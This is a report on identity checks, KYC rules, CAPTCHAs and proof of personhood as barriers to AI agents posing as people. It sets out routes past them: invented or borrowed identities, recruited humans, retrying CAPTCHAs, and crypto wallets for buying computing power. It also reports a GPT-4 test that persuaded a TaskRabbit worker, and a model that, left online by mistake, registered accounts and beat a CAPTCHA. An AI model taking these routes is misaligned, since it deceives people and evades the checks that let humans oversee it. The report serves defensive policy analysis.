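# Identity checks and proof of personhood as barriers to AI systems acting as people

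## What does an identity check test, and what would an AI have to get past?

In an identity check, a bank, website, company registry or public office tries to establish that a person is behind an application. People must pass such checks to do many of the things that bring money, standing or authority, from opening an account to taking up a public post. For most of the checks' history, those trying to cheat them were human fraudsters, sometimes using simple software. A newer kind of applicant is the AI agent, an AI system that acts through software, for example by browsing, paying or sending messages, with little human direction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the agent as working in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. They add that some systems assume there is a human on the other side, an assumption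 that is becoming less reliable.

In April 2026, Meow Technologies, a San Francisco business-banking company, launched the service that comes closest, of any on the market, to letting an AI agent obtain a bank account under its own control. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, promised that an agent could handle the "full onboarding, KYC included". Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and similar firms to identify customers and watch their activity. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) likewise described a service that needs no human to initiate any action.

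*Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* (Arvanaghi, 2026), a later post by Meow's chief executive, describes the process more exactly. The agent signs up with an email address, fetches the passcode from the user's inbox, and submits the company's details. It then sends a link to the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of whose name is on its papers. The owner gives a social security number, a photo of a driving licence and a selfie to Plaid, an outside verification firm, and the agent sees only the result. Once the owner has passed, the agent gets an access key. By default, the key lets it read the account and prepare payments for a human to approve, but the owner can let it pay on its own within preset limits.

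Crawford (2026), in *Founder Identity Verification*, calls the identity step the "single human-touch moment" in the process, and Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) says that the legal account holder is the human or the verified company, not the agent. These sources are a seller and one of its investors, but they are easier to believe on this point because it weakens their sales pitch. Software did nearly all the work of opening the account and could afterwards spend from it, but one human still had to prove who they were. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on AI agents in markets, had already described the same obstacle, saying that verification typically requires a human to intervene, which prevents fully autonomous operation.

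### Five questions a check can ask

Meow's human step combines several tests that other checks run separately, and an AI is more likely to pass some than others.

The least demanding check is whether the applicant is human. A CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, tests only this. It doesn't establish who the person is or whether they have passed before.

Some services therefore check whether the applicant is a human with no other account there. Methods of showing this are called proof of personhood. They are meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many participants by holding many identities. This concern predates modern AI, since one person can run fifty accounts by hand. One version of proof of personhood is the personhood credential, a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

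A bank usually needs to know which human it is dealing with. Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person, usually from documents, records and a face comparison. Under the US government's technical standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the service must first establish that the claimed identity picks out one individual among the people it serves. It must then confirm that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, and finally that the applicant is the true owner of both. The document check catches a forged passport, and the ownership check should catch someone using a stolen genuine one. The standard also limits the word "person" to natural persons, meaning human beings, so an AI agent cannot be the subject of identity proofing under it.

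A liveness check adds to the ownership test by testing whether a face or other biometric comes from a live person present at that moment, rather than from a recording or a generated image. This matters because other people can easily obtain evidence of someone's identity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that malicious actors can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports.

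Finally, a check can test whether the human is legally able to take an action and answerable for it afterwards. A ten-year-old could pass every check for being human, unique, correctly identified and physically present, and still be unable to take out a loan. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, including a company. Machines have no such status of their own, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes, and without a legal entity to sponsor them they cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements.

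US bank rules cover accounts opened for entities that are not legal persons, though the drafters had clubs in mind. Under the definitions for banks from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, the customer is normally the person who opens the account. If someone opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club", the customer is the individual who opened it. FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* shows the same wording in force in January 2025. If "entity" is read broadly enough to include software, a human who opens an account for an agent becomes the bank's customer, and the definition does not cover an agent that applies without a human. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, treats the matter as less settled. It says that existing rules assume human account holders, and raises the question of who the customer is once an agent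 controls a payment account and transacts independently.

The table shows which of the five questions each of five common checks is meant to answer. It doesn't show how often the answers are correct.

| Check | A human? | No other account here? | Which human? | Present now? | Legally able and answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Yes | No | No | No particular human | No |
| KYC check | Indirectly | Sometimes, within one firm | Yes | Only with a liveness check or a meeting | Yes, in part |
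| Government ID, shown alone | Indirectly | No, though its number can expose repeats | Yes | No | In part, such as age |
| Proof of personhood | Yes | Yes, within one scheme | Usually not, by design | At enrolment and any re-check | No |
| In-person appearance | Yes | Only with records of past visits | Only with documents or biometrics | Yes | Depends on the occasion |

No row has a plain yes in every column, so institutions compensate by combining checks. A notary, for example, asks to see a passport and requires its holder to appear in person.

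### Ways past a check

An applicant who cannot honestly pass has a handful of routes, and they attack different columns of the table.

A synthetic identity belongs to no real person; someone has invented it outright or assembled it from real and invented details. An AI could in principle create one with no human help. The UK AI Security Institute ran an early test of this in *RepliBench*, a set of tasks that measures whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive outside human control. In one task, models had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated ID good enough to fool a simple, simulated KYC check. Seven leading models of the time failed completely, and many tried to draw the card from basic shapes in code. The result is weak evidence about current systems, because better image generators appeared after the test and the Institute expected scores to rise substantially.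 Even a later success would not show that an AI could get past a bank's checks, because the simulated check was simple.

A borrowed identity is a real person's identity that someone or something else uses, with or without that person's consent. Its advantage over an invented identity is that the records are true, so they match. The check can then catch only a mismatch between the documents and whoever presents them, which is why so much now depends on the liveness check.

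A recruited human, meaning someone paid or persuaded to do for an AI system what it cannot do or is not allowed to do, can close that gap too. The market for the easiest task, solving CAPTCHAs, is old and very cheap. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports stable prices of between $1 and $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved by low-wage workers. The worker passes the test honestly, and the proof of passing goes back to the software that requested it. This evidence concerns people running automated software, not AI agents that hired workers themselves, but the arrangement does not require the customer to be human. Hiring someone to appear on camera with their own passport presumably costs more, since it asks more of them.

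In delegated access, a person answers the identity check truthfully to obtain an account or credential, then lets an agent use it, as Meow's customers do. The person is the agent's principal, the one on whose behalf it acts. Whether the provider permits this depends on its contract terms.

The last possibility is to use services that require no identity check. The US customer-identification rule covers accounts, and FinCEN's definition of an account excludes services that create no formal banking relationship, such as cashing a cheque or buying a money order, though other rules may still apply to them. Cryptocurrency is better suited to software, since a wallet is essentially a set of cryptographic keys that a program can generate without applying to anyone. The models that failed the KYC task in the AI Security Institute's tests were strong at handling cryptocurrency transactions. *Giving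 AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes companies already working to give agents autonomous access to money through both blockchains and ordinary payment networks. An agent with a wallet can hold and send funds, but it faces identity checks again when it tries to convert them into a bank balance through a regulated exchange or to rent an office.

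### Why a check at sign-up says little about who acts later

All five questions are about the moment when the check is done. If a man opens an account on Monday and gives the password to his brother or to a piece of software on Tuesday, Monday's answers are still correct about him, but he is no longer the one using the account.

The rules often let one identity check cover later accounts. FinCEN's definition of a customer excludes a person who already has an account, if the bank reasonably believes it knows who that person is. Meow reuses an owner's verification for later companies under the same profile, and Crawford says the agent does not ask again for the documents or the selfie. One selfie can therefore support several companies and accounts, all of which an agent may run.

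Criminals exploit the same gap. CFOtech Australia, a trade publication, reports that some vendors pass the biometric and document checks themselves, then sell the verified accounts. Legitimate agents raise a milder version of the problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an organisation dealing with a customer's agent does not know whether the customer authorised it, how far that authority goes, or whether it is still the agent the customer configured.

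Repeating the check helps somewhat. Adler and colleagues include expiry or regular re-authentication in their definition of a personhood credential system because holders can sell their credentials or have them stolen. But a new selfie shows only that the right person was available when it was taken. Finding out who makes the decisions between checks would require something else, such as monitoring the account's behavior or asking for approval of each large payment, and the person may approve those payments without reading the requests.

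### What an account costs

Few checks stop everyone or nobody, so it helps to have a measure for the range in between. Suppose one attempt at a check costs *c*, counting everything the attempt uses up: documents, computing, hired labour. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, and the applicant can repeat a failed one at the same price, getting through once takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The average cost of an account is therefore

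*c* / *p*

and the account pays only if it earns more than that before the provider closes it.

Suppose an attempt costs $25 and works half the time, so each account costs $50 on average. If an account brings in $10 a week, it has to survive for more than five weeks to make a profit. A better check that cut the pass rate to 5% would raise the cost to $500 per account, which would take almost a year to earn back. A provider can get a similar effect without changing the sign-up process by finding and closing bad accounts sooner.

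*COGNITION* (2025), a study of AI models as CAPTCHA solvers, reports an expected cost per successful solve of less than ten cents for the CAPTCHA types that the models handle well.

Criminal markets give a rough estimate of the same quantity for identity checks, with human fraudsters as the customers. In the analysis that CFOtech Australia describes, a basic bundle of identity data costs about $30, while cryptocurrency accounts that have already passed verification sell for $200 to $400. The analysts take the markup as a sign that many criminals struggle with verification. By the formula, a seller who pays $30 per attempt must succeed at least 15% of the time to break even at $200, or 7.5% of the time at $400. Labour and profit would push the true rate higher, while cheaper data or using one bundle for several attempts would lower it. These are asking prices reported in the trade press, so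 they support little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The formula does not account for providers recognising a face or a device from an earlier failure, which makes the next attempt harder, so *p* falls with repeated attempts. It also leaves out punishment. A human fraudster or a recruited human risks prison, but an AI agent acting without a principal faces no obvious equivalent.

### A barrier, a cost, a cap and a trail

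A check that an AI can get past may still be worth having, depending on its purpose. A check is a barrier if the AI can't get through however many times it tries, so that *p* is zero. Adler and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on two possible barriers: AI systems cannot pass for people offline, and they cannot forge state-of-the-art cryptography. Both claims are about an AI acting alone. If an AI can pay someone to walk into an office, the check costs it that person's wage, and deters only uses of the account that earn less than that.

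A cap limits how many accounts one actor can hold, however valuable each one is. Phone numbers and email addresses make poor caps because, as the same paper argues, they are not scarce enough to show that one holder is distinct from another. If a cap of one account per human works, each additional account requires another human. That would ruin a scheme that depends on ten thousand fake reviewers, but it does nothing to stop an agent that needs only one bank account.

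A trail can give investigators a human to find, though the account stays open and under the agent's control. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks that would provide such a trail by identifying who operates an agent, what legal person ultimately stands behind it, and who can pause it or revoke its authority when something goes wrong. How useful the trail is depends on how the agent gained access. If access was delegated, the trail leads to a principal who chose to let the agent act and can shut it off. A stolen identity leads to the victim, a synthetic identity leads to no real person, and a recruited human may know only that a stranger paid them for ten minutes' work.

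## Can CAPTCHAs still tell people from AI systems?

Solving a CAPTCHA is no longer good evidence of being human. In 2026 tests, the best AI agent solved nine in ten standard CAPTCHAs on clean pages. Agents did worse on cluttered pages, and much worse when software also examined how they clicked and dragged. When an agent fails, a hired person can solve the puzzle for a fraction of a cent.

### From distorted letters to behaviour scores

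Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the idea behind CAPTCHAs in their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. A computer generates the problem and grades the answer. A correct answer is evidence of a person only while the problem stays hard for software. Progress in AI therefore weakens the test, and anyone who writes a program that beats it has also solved a hard AI problem.

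The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted text. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how deep learning made software good at reading such text, and how designers then switched to puzzles that were hard to reason about. A visitor might have to pick out every picture containing a bus, drag a jigsaw piece into a gap, or click icons in a given order.

Many sites now also score the visitor's behaviour and device. The third version of Google's reCAPTCHA shows no puzzle. It runs in the background and produces a risk estimate, which the site uses to decide whether to admit the visitor, test them further or block them. Mainstream CAPTCHAs rely on mouse movements and click timing, according to Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026). Most published tests of AI agents cover only the puzzles, so their scores probably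 overstate how often an agent would get into a site that also uses these signals.

### How well agents do

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested agents on 20 types of interactive puzzle. It left out distorted text and simple image classification because basic models could already solve both. Each agent received screenshots from a browser and responded by clicking, dragging or typing. Humans averaged 93.3%. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 40.0%, and the next best scored 25.0%. Each run included only one puzzle of each type, so a single puzzle could change an agent's score by five percentage points.

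Models scored much higher in a test from June 2026. In *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on ten families of puzzle. They then added irrelevant or deceptive content around the puzzles, made some puzzles harder, and in a final condition also checked the solving process. The table shows the three leading models' success rates.

| Model | Clean pages | Pages with distractions | Harder puzzles (five families) | Solving process also checked (eight families) |
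|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The two studies used different puzzles, so the rise from 40% to 90% does not establish a trend. For instance, HLL includes distorted text, which four of the eight models tested transcribed perfectly on clean pages.

Distractions lowered Claude's score by about eleven points and Gemini's by eight, but GPT-5.4's score did not fall. Its score on slider puzzles rose from 68.5% to 100% on the cluttered pages. Clutter is unlikely to explain this improvement, so the scores must also vary for other reasons, and differences of a few points mean little.

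The process check had a much larger effect. To pass, an agent needed the right answer and a record of clicks and drags consistent with having worked it out. Claude's pass rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on the same eight families, and from 96.5% to zero on a tile-reordering puzzle. Agents evidently often reach the right answer in ways that would look odd in a person. But Song and colleagues wrote these rules themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial bot detector. They also tested general-purpose models, whereas someone who wanted to beat such a check could train a model on recordings of valid solutions.

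### What training and tools add

Chen and colleagues showed that training can make a model much better at solving CAPTCHA puzzles. They built software that generates seven types of CAPTCHA along with the answers. They gave a second model each answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and they also collected corrections of failed attempts. Training on this material raised an openly available model's score from 39.3% to 84.2% on 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator. GPT-5.4 scored 56.8% on those puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 59.9%.

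The trained system, ReCAP, did less well on types of CAPTCHA that were not in its training data. Its published scores on 26 such real-world types average about 43%, compared with 31% for the model before training. It solved every example of one type and none of another. The skill transfers to new types, but a site whose puzzle differs enough from the training set still has some protection.

That protection may not last. Sites need software that can generate unlimited new puzzles and grade the answers, and the same kind of software makes it easy to train AI systems to solve them. *CaptchaMind* (2026) includes 16,000 generated puzzles in eight categories, which people could not tell apart from real ones. *CaptchaArena* (2026), a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs, followed in September.

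Agents can also improve without retraining, with better software around them. ZDNet Korea's *"나는 로봇이 아닙니다" 무너지다* reports a November 2025 Columbia University study in which leading models averaged 15.7% when they answered directly. An agent that split the work among specialised modules averaged 83.9% across seven puzzle types.

In a smaller study that Help Net Security describes, two researchers in Bern tested AI models and a simple script on ten picture-rotation puzzles. The script solved all ten, each in a few thousandths of a second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven. GPT-4o and Grok each solved one without the script and all ten when they could call it. Gemini rejected some of the script's correct answers and lost a fifth of the available marks. Ten puzzles are too few to rank the models, but the jump from one to ten shows why a model's score without tools is a poor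 guide to what an agent can do with them.

People chose the task and set up the agent in all these studies, so the studies measure whether an AI can pass a CAPTCHA, not whether it would try to on its own initiative.

These results also cover no models newer than the first half of 2026. The evidence on later models is anecdotal and mixed. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts a transcript of a powerful Claude model struggling with a simple odd-one-out puzzle with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-themed game. Schneier concludes that it is hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could be true, since the models and puzzles differed. The 90% score in HLL is not necessarily a ceiling, because the model that achieved it has had several successors.

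### Why 40% can be enough

A person who fails a CAPTCHA normally gets another, and so does an agent. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that solves only 40% of CAPTCHAs would still get about 92% of the accounts it applied for if it had five tries at each.

Allowing fewer tries would block more AI agents, but also more people. At the human success rate in Open CaptchaWorld, a site that allowed only one try would turn away about one person in fifteen. Allowing a second try would let in more than 99% of people, but also 64% of the agents.

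How much retries help an agent depends on whether each try is independent of the last, as well as on the number of tries. Suppose an agent has a 40% success rate because it always solves two of five puzzle types and never solves the other three. If the site picks a type at random for each try, the agent has a 92% chance of passing within five tries. If the site keeps serving the type the agent just failed, its chance stays at 40% however often it tries. Real agents are somewhere between these two cases. On HLL's clean pages, GPT-5.4's success rate ranged from 25% on ordered icons to 100% on text.

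Time limits also help. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested 2025 models on the puzzle version of reCAPTCHA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, but GPT-5 did far worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges expired. Time limits become less effective as models get faster. After several failures, a site can also block an internet address or device, or give harder puzzles. Harder puzzles cut Claude's score in HLL to 62%.

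All of these measures affect human visitors too. The United Nations University (UNU) cites an estimate by GeeTest, a CAPTCHA supplier, that at least 15% of website users fail CAPTCHAs because of inaccessible design. Older people and people with disabilities have particular trouble. UNU also cites a sign-up form whose completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. A business that loses customers to its own check has a reason to keep the check easy, which also makes it easier for AI agents to pass.

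### Human solvers made it a price long ago

Even a CAPTCHA that no AI could solve would not keep software out, because the software's operator can pay a person to solve it. In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues studied services that sold human solutions for about $1 per thousand. The customers ran bots, mostly simple ones, long before AI agents existed. CAPTCHAs added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account, which made only some kinds of bulk spam unprofitable.

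Human solvers still charge only a few dollars per thousand CAPTCHAs, so they may be cheaper than a leading AI model. An agent working alone would need a way to pay them and send them the puzzle, or it could talk someone into helping, as GPT-4 did with a TaskRabbit worker in a 2023 test that researchers arranged.

An agent doesn't need to pay anyone to solve a CAPTCHA if the person it works for is willing to help. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that lets a person take over an agent's session at any moment, and gives an unexpected CAPTCHA as one example of when this helps. The site correctly detects a human when the person solves the puzzle, but that person may leave seconds later while the agent carries on in the same browser.

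### Do the newer defences show that a human is acting?

One response is to design puzzles around the weaknesses of current agents. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduces 27 new families of such puzzles, and a computer can generate and grade nearly all of them. This provides a steady supply of new puzzles, but it also gives AI developers the material they need to train agents to solve them.

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, change when the test happens. Instead of one check at sign-up, an account must keep passing short, timed challenges to stay active. Each challenge belongs to one account and one period, so nobody can solve it in advance or reuse the answer. If an attacker has *m* people available, and each can solve at most τ challenges in a period, then the number of accounts *s* that the attacker can keep active satisfies

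*s* ≤ *m* × τ

Doubling the number of fake accounts therefore doubles the human work needed in every period. This partly fixes a weakness of ordinary CAPTCHAs, which require work once for each account and then let it run indefinitely.

The price per account could still be very low. The slowest challenges in the trial took people about 15 seconds each, or roughly 240 an hour. If every account had to solve one a day, one worker on an eight-hour shift could keep about 1,900 accounts active. Even at ten times today's price for human CAPTCHA solving, an account would cost less than $15 a year.

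The bound also assumes that AI can almost never complete a challenge within the time limit. The evidence comes from 30 participants and an unspecified set of publicly available models, and the researchers call it illustrative. People succeeded on 85% to 100% of challenges, depending on the type. The models succeeded on 12% of visual matching challenges, 18% of quick reasoning challenges, and almost none that involved speaking, moving or following a moving target. Slow responses caused many of the failures. The researchers also did not train or adapt the models for the task, and ReCAP's results suggest that training could make a large difference.

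Allowing retries also weakens the proposal, under which an account stays active if it passes at least one challenge in a period. If a platform offered five challenges per period and each attempt were independent, a model that passed 18% of the time would keep about 63% of its accounts active without human help. The platform would have to strictly limit the number of challenges, but then more honest users would lose their accounts through an occasional mistake.

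Maleki and colleagues accept that attackers can hire people and relay challenges to them in real time. A correct answer shows only that a person, or a fast enough program, spent a few seconds on the challenge. An AI agent can still write every post and make every decision between challenges.

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with a check of the visitor's hardware. A chip in the visitor's phone or laptop signs a message with a secret key, and the manufacturer or another trusted company confirms that the signature came from a genuine device. The site can then admit the visitor. This is less of a nuisance for people, and it should hinder bots that run on rented servers and pretend to be phones.

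An agent that controls the browser on its user's laptop passes a check for a genuine device, because the laptop is one. Some devices can also require a fingerprint or face scan before they sign, which shows that an enrolled user was there to unlock the device, but that user can then leave the agent to work. Signed identities would let agents identify themselves as software, but an agent posing as a human could operate without one.

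Attestation is more useful for limiting the number of accounts. If a service allowed one account per device and a basic phone cost $100, a thousand accounts would require $100,000 worth of phones, compared with a few dollars for CAPTCHA solutions. But the same phones could open a thousand accounts at another service the next day, whereas Maleki and colleagues' scheme requires additional human time for every challenge.

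### What an email address and a CAPTCHA protect

Many services ask only for a working email address and a solved CAPTCHA. The address adds little evidence that the applicant is a person, because software can also read an inbox.

In one of the security-test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a configuration error had left its Mythos 5 model connected to the internet. According to Sophos, a security company, the model created an email address and registered an account on a public software registry. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* reports that it got past the CAPTCHA after repeated failures. A single case can't establish a success rate, but it shows that an AI system has completed this kind of sign-up by itself.

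An agent with such an account can do whatever the service allows anonymous users to do. It can publish text or software under an invented name, write to strangers, leave reviews and build a history that makes the account look trustworthy. An agent that can get many accounts can also make one opinion look widely held. The account doesn't come with a verified name or a way to hold ordinary money, so an agent that wants to be paid into a bank account will have to pass a check that identifies it as a specific person.

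## What do know-your-customer rules and government ID demand of a new customer?

A bank in the United States or the European Union must connect each new account to a named human, or to a company or similar body with named humans behind it. An AI that applied as itself would have nobody to name, so the bank would have to turn it down. The rules give banks more leeway in how they check those names, and leave out many of the businesses an AI might want to buy from.

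### Where the rules come from

The international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as published by the Task Force's Caribbean counterpart, requires a financial institution to check a customer when it begins a business relationship, handles a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, makes certain wire transfers, suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or doubts the details it already holds. The institution must verify the customer's identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". The independence requirement is difficult for an AI to meet because somebody else must already have a record of the applicant.

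Each country decides how to impose these duties. The US imposes them on banks through the Customer Identification Program rule, whose current text is in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. The European Union does so through *Regulation EU 2024 1624* (2024), which applies to most of the businesses it covers from 10 July 2027. Until then, requirements for opening accounts remotely differ between member states and kinds of business, as In Principle's law-firm guide *Remote onboarding of new customers* explains.

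### Opening an account from a phone

A US bank must first collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. A US person must give a taxpayer number, while a foreigner can give a passport number instead. The EU regulation also requires the customer's place of birth, nationality and, if they have one, national identification number. Software can type all of this into an online form as easily as a person can.

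The bank then checks whether the details are true. The US rule lets it use documents, other sources, or both. The document is normally an unexpired government ID with a photograph. Other sources include credit agencies, public databases and references from other banks. Either way, the bank must form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer.

A US bank can therefore satisfy this rule without seeing a document or a face. Many banks ask for more, but the legal minimum gives little protection against a borrowed identity. The bank may also open the account first and finish verifying the customer within a "reasonable time", and it decides how much the customer can use the account until then. The delay could help an applicant who needs the account for only a few days.

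EU banks will have less freedom to delay identity checks, because they will normally have to verify a customer before the relationship begins. They can open an account before verification if they block transactions until the main checks are complete, and they can postpone verification by up to 60 days for lower-risk customers.

The next step is to match the applicant to the documents. The US rule does not expressly require a face comparison. In the EU, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has drafted standards that would require one whenever a bank relies on a document sent remotely. According to In Principle, the bank will need controls to ensure that the person presenting the document is the person pictured in it. The images must be clear enough to recognise that person unambiguously, and the process must stop automatically if any doubt arises about their identity.

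The bank then screens the customer by comparing their name with official lists, which under the US rule are lists of known or suspected terrorists. EU banks must also check for people under financial sanctions and for politicians, their relatives and their close associates. Screening can catch a listed person who applies under their own name, but not an AI that uses an invented name or the name of a real person who isn't listed.

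Once an account is open, an EU bank must keep comparing the account's transactions with what it knows about the customer, their business and, where necessary, the source of the money. It must also repeat its identity checks if it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for them. This second duty is the main legal safeguard against an account changing hands after sign-up, but it applies only if the bank has a reason to doubt. If a design company's account pays designers and receives fees from clients, the transactions look the same whether the owner or an AI agent makes them.

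The EU regulation also limits how far banks can automate these checks. Software may recommend accepting or refusing a customer, but the decision must be subject to "meaningful human intervention". An AI applicant may therefore have to get past a human reviewer as well as a program. The human review adds less protection if the reviewer approves a few hundred recommendations a day without studying each file.

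Banks in the US and EU must keep identification records for years. In the EU, the five-year period can also start when a bank refuses an applicant, so failed applications leave a record too. A US bank may rely on another regulated institution's checks if this is reasonable and the other institution certifies its procedures every year. This spares customers some repeated checks, but if one institution makes a mistake, several can open accounts they should have refused.

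### Why a signed credential is harder to fake than a card

A bank that checks an identity card from a photograph can examine the typeface, the layout and the way light falls on the card. A good enough forgery will still pass, and image generators keep improving.

A bank can verify a digital credential by checking its signature instead of judging a picture, so a more realistic picture doesn't help a forger. The issuing government computes the signature from the holder's data using a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to exactly that data. If a forger changes one digit of the birth date, the check fails. For the same reason, a passport's signed chip is better evidence than a photograph of its data page.

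To get past a signature check, an attacker would need the issuer's secret key, a real person's credential, or a way to trick the issuer into signing false data. Signatures therefore protect strongly against forged documents but less well against borrowed identities. If a person unlocks their phone for an AI agent, or for a stranger who pays them, the signature it presents is still valid.

The reliability of a digital ID also depends on how carefully the issuer checked the person's identity. EU law grades electronic identification by assurance level, and banks will be able to use the "substantial" and "high" levels. The US government's Digital Identity Guidelines use numbered levels. Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases* describes two US companies that combine digital and in-person checks to issue credentials at the third identity assurance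 level, IAL3. In-person checks make it harder for software to enrol by itself, though someone could still hire a person to attend.

The EU is building its system around the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds signed credentials. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that wallets must meet the "high" level and let people disclose only part of their data. For example, a user can prove they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth.

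AMLA's *Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026) would make electronic identification the standard way to verify a remote customer, though the European Commission could still change the draft. A bank could accept a document over video or by photograph only if electronic identification was unavailable or the customer could not reasonably be expected to provide it. The bank would have to be able to justify each exception to its supervisor.

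Financial firms objected to this order of preference during the consultation, arguing that they should be free to use other methods that met existing guidelines. The European Banking Authority saw merit in the complaint but replied that the regulation itself would have to change first.

### Three working wallets in November 2026

Every EU member state must offer a digital ID wallet by 24 December 2026. Italy opened its wallet to all citizens and residents on 23 November, a month before the deadline. Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public* reports that only Denmark's and France's were also live.

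An October count by Geert Peters, a product manager at Mobile ID, suggests that few others were close. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) quotes him as saying that Italy, Greece and Denmark were ready to launch, six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria had admitted it would be late. This was an industry speaker's tally of what governments claimed, and it did not list France among the countries ready to launch.

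Several countries have announced later dates. Germany is aiming for 2 January 2027 and Sweden for 2028 at the earliest, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe's rollout picture remains uneven*. Biometric Update's *Finland, Bulgaria establish oversight for EUDI Wallet, but differ in practical readiness* gives 2027 for Finland, and its *Wultra-led consortium wins Czech EUDI Wallet concession* reports that the Czech wallet is due at the end of 2027.

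In November, the Commission's public register listed no national wallet as certified, not even those already live. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* quotes an executive at Signicat, an identity company, who thinks meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027. The draft banking standards require the user's address, but wallets need not hold it, so a bank may have to verify it separately.

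Banks will have to accept wallets from December 2027, but wallet use is voluntary, and In Principle notes that no business may make having one a condition of service. Banks must therefore keep another way to open an account, and an attacker will choose whichever way is cheapest. If opening an account with a forged document costs $300, an attacker can still get one for $300 even if the wallet is unbreakable.

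The wallet could still help indirectly. Once most genuine customers use one, banks will receive fewer photographed documents and can examine each more closely. They can also ask why an applicant from a country with a working wallet isn't using it. Only three wallets are live, so that question makes sense for few applicants, although some countries have other electronic IDs that would qualify.

Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* describes a clause in a draft German law that would let a ministry approve extra verification methods without a vote in parliament. Critics fear that the clause could bring back identification by video call, which German healthcare had phased out over security and access concerns. The article also reports an objection that signed credentials could harm privacy, because services that pool the credentials they receive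 could track a user's activity across services.

### Which businesses don't have to ask

Only certain kinds of business must check their customers. The EU regulation covers banks, payment firms and companies that exchange or hold cryptocurrency for customers, as well as some businesses outside finance, including estate agents, notaries and gambling companies. A cryptocurrency exchange must identify and verify a customer even for a one-off transaction below €1,000. Banks and exchanges may not keep anonymous accounts.

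The ban on anonymous accounts does not cover companies that only supply the hardware or software for a self-held wallet and have no access to or control over it. An AI agent that creates its own wallet has no account provider to identify it.

The regulation instead requires exchanges to assess the risk of transfers to and from self-held wallets and take at least one measure to reduce it. An exchange could identify the person at the other end, but it could instead ask for more information about where the money came from or monitor the transactions more closely. So an agent could send money to an exchange's customer without the exchange establishing who sent it.

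Supervisors can also exempt issuers of some low-risk prepaid products from identifying customers, but not from sanctions screening or monitoring transactions. To qualify, a product must hold no more than €150, work only with the issuer or a network of providers, and not be reloadable or exchangeable for cash or cryptocurrency. An AI could do little with one such card and would need many to buy anything expensive.

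To grow, an AI would most need computing power and access to other AI models. The US rule binds banks, and the EU's customer checks are written around finance and a few trades prone to money laundering, so neither is designed for companies that rent out servers or sell access to models. If a customer pays such a company by card, the company has some assurance because the card issuer should have identified the cardholder. It has much less if the customer pays from a self-held wallet. If an agent earned cryptocurrency by selling software and spent it with a server company that asked for no ID, it could buy computing power without using a bank or an exchange.

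Other laws or a supplier's own policy may require customer checks before a sale. These checks could stop an AI from buying computing power unless a person passed them on its behalf, even if the AI had earned the money without passing any check.

### Could an AI apply honestly?

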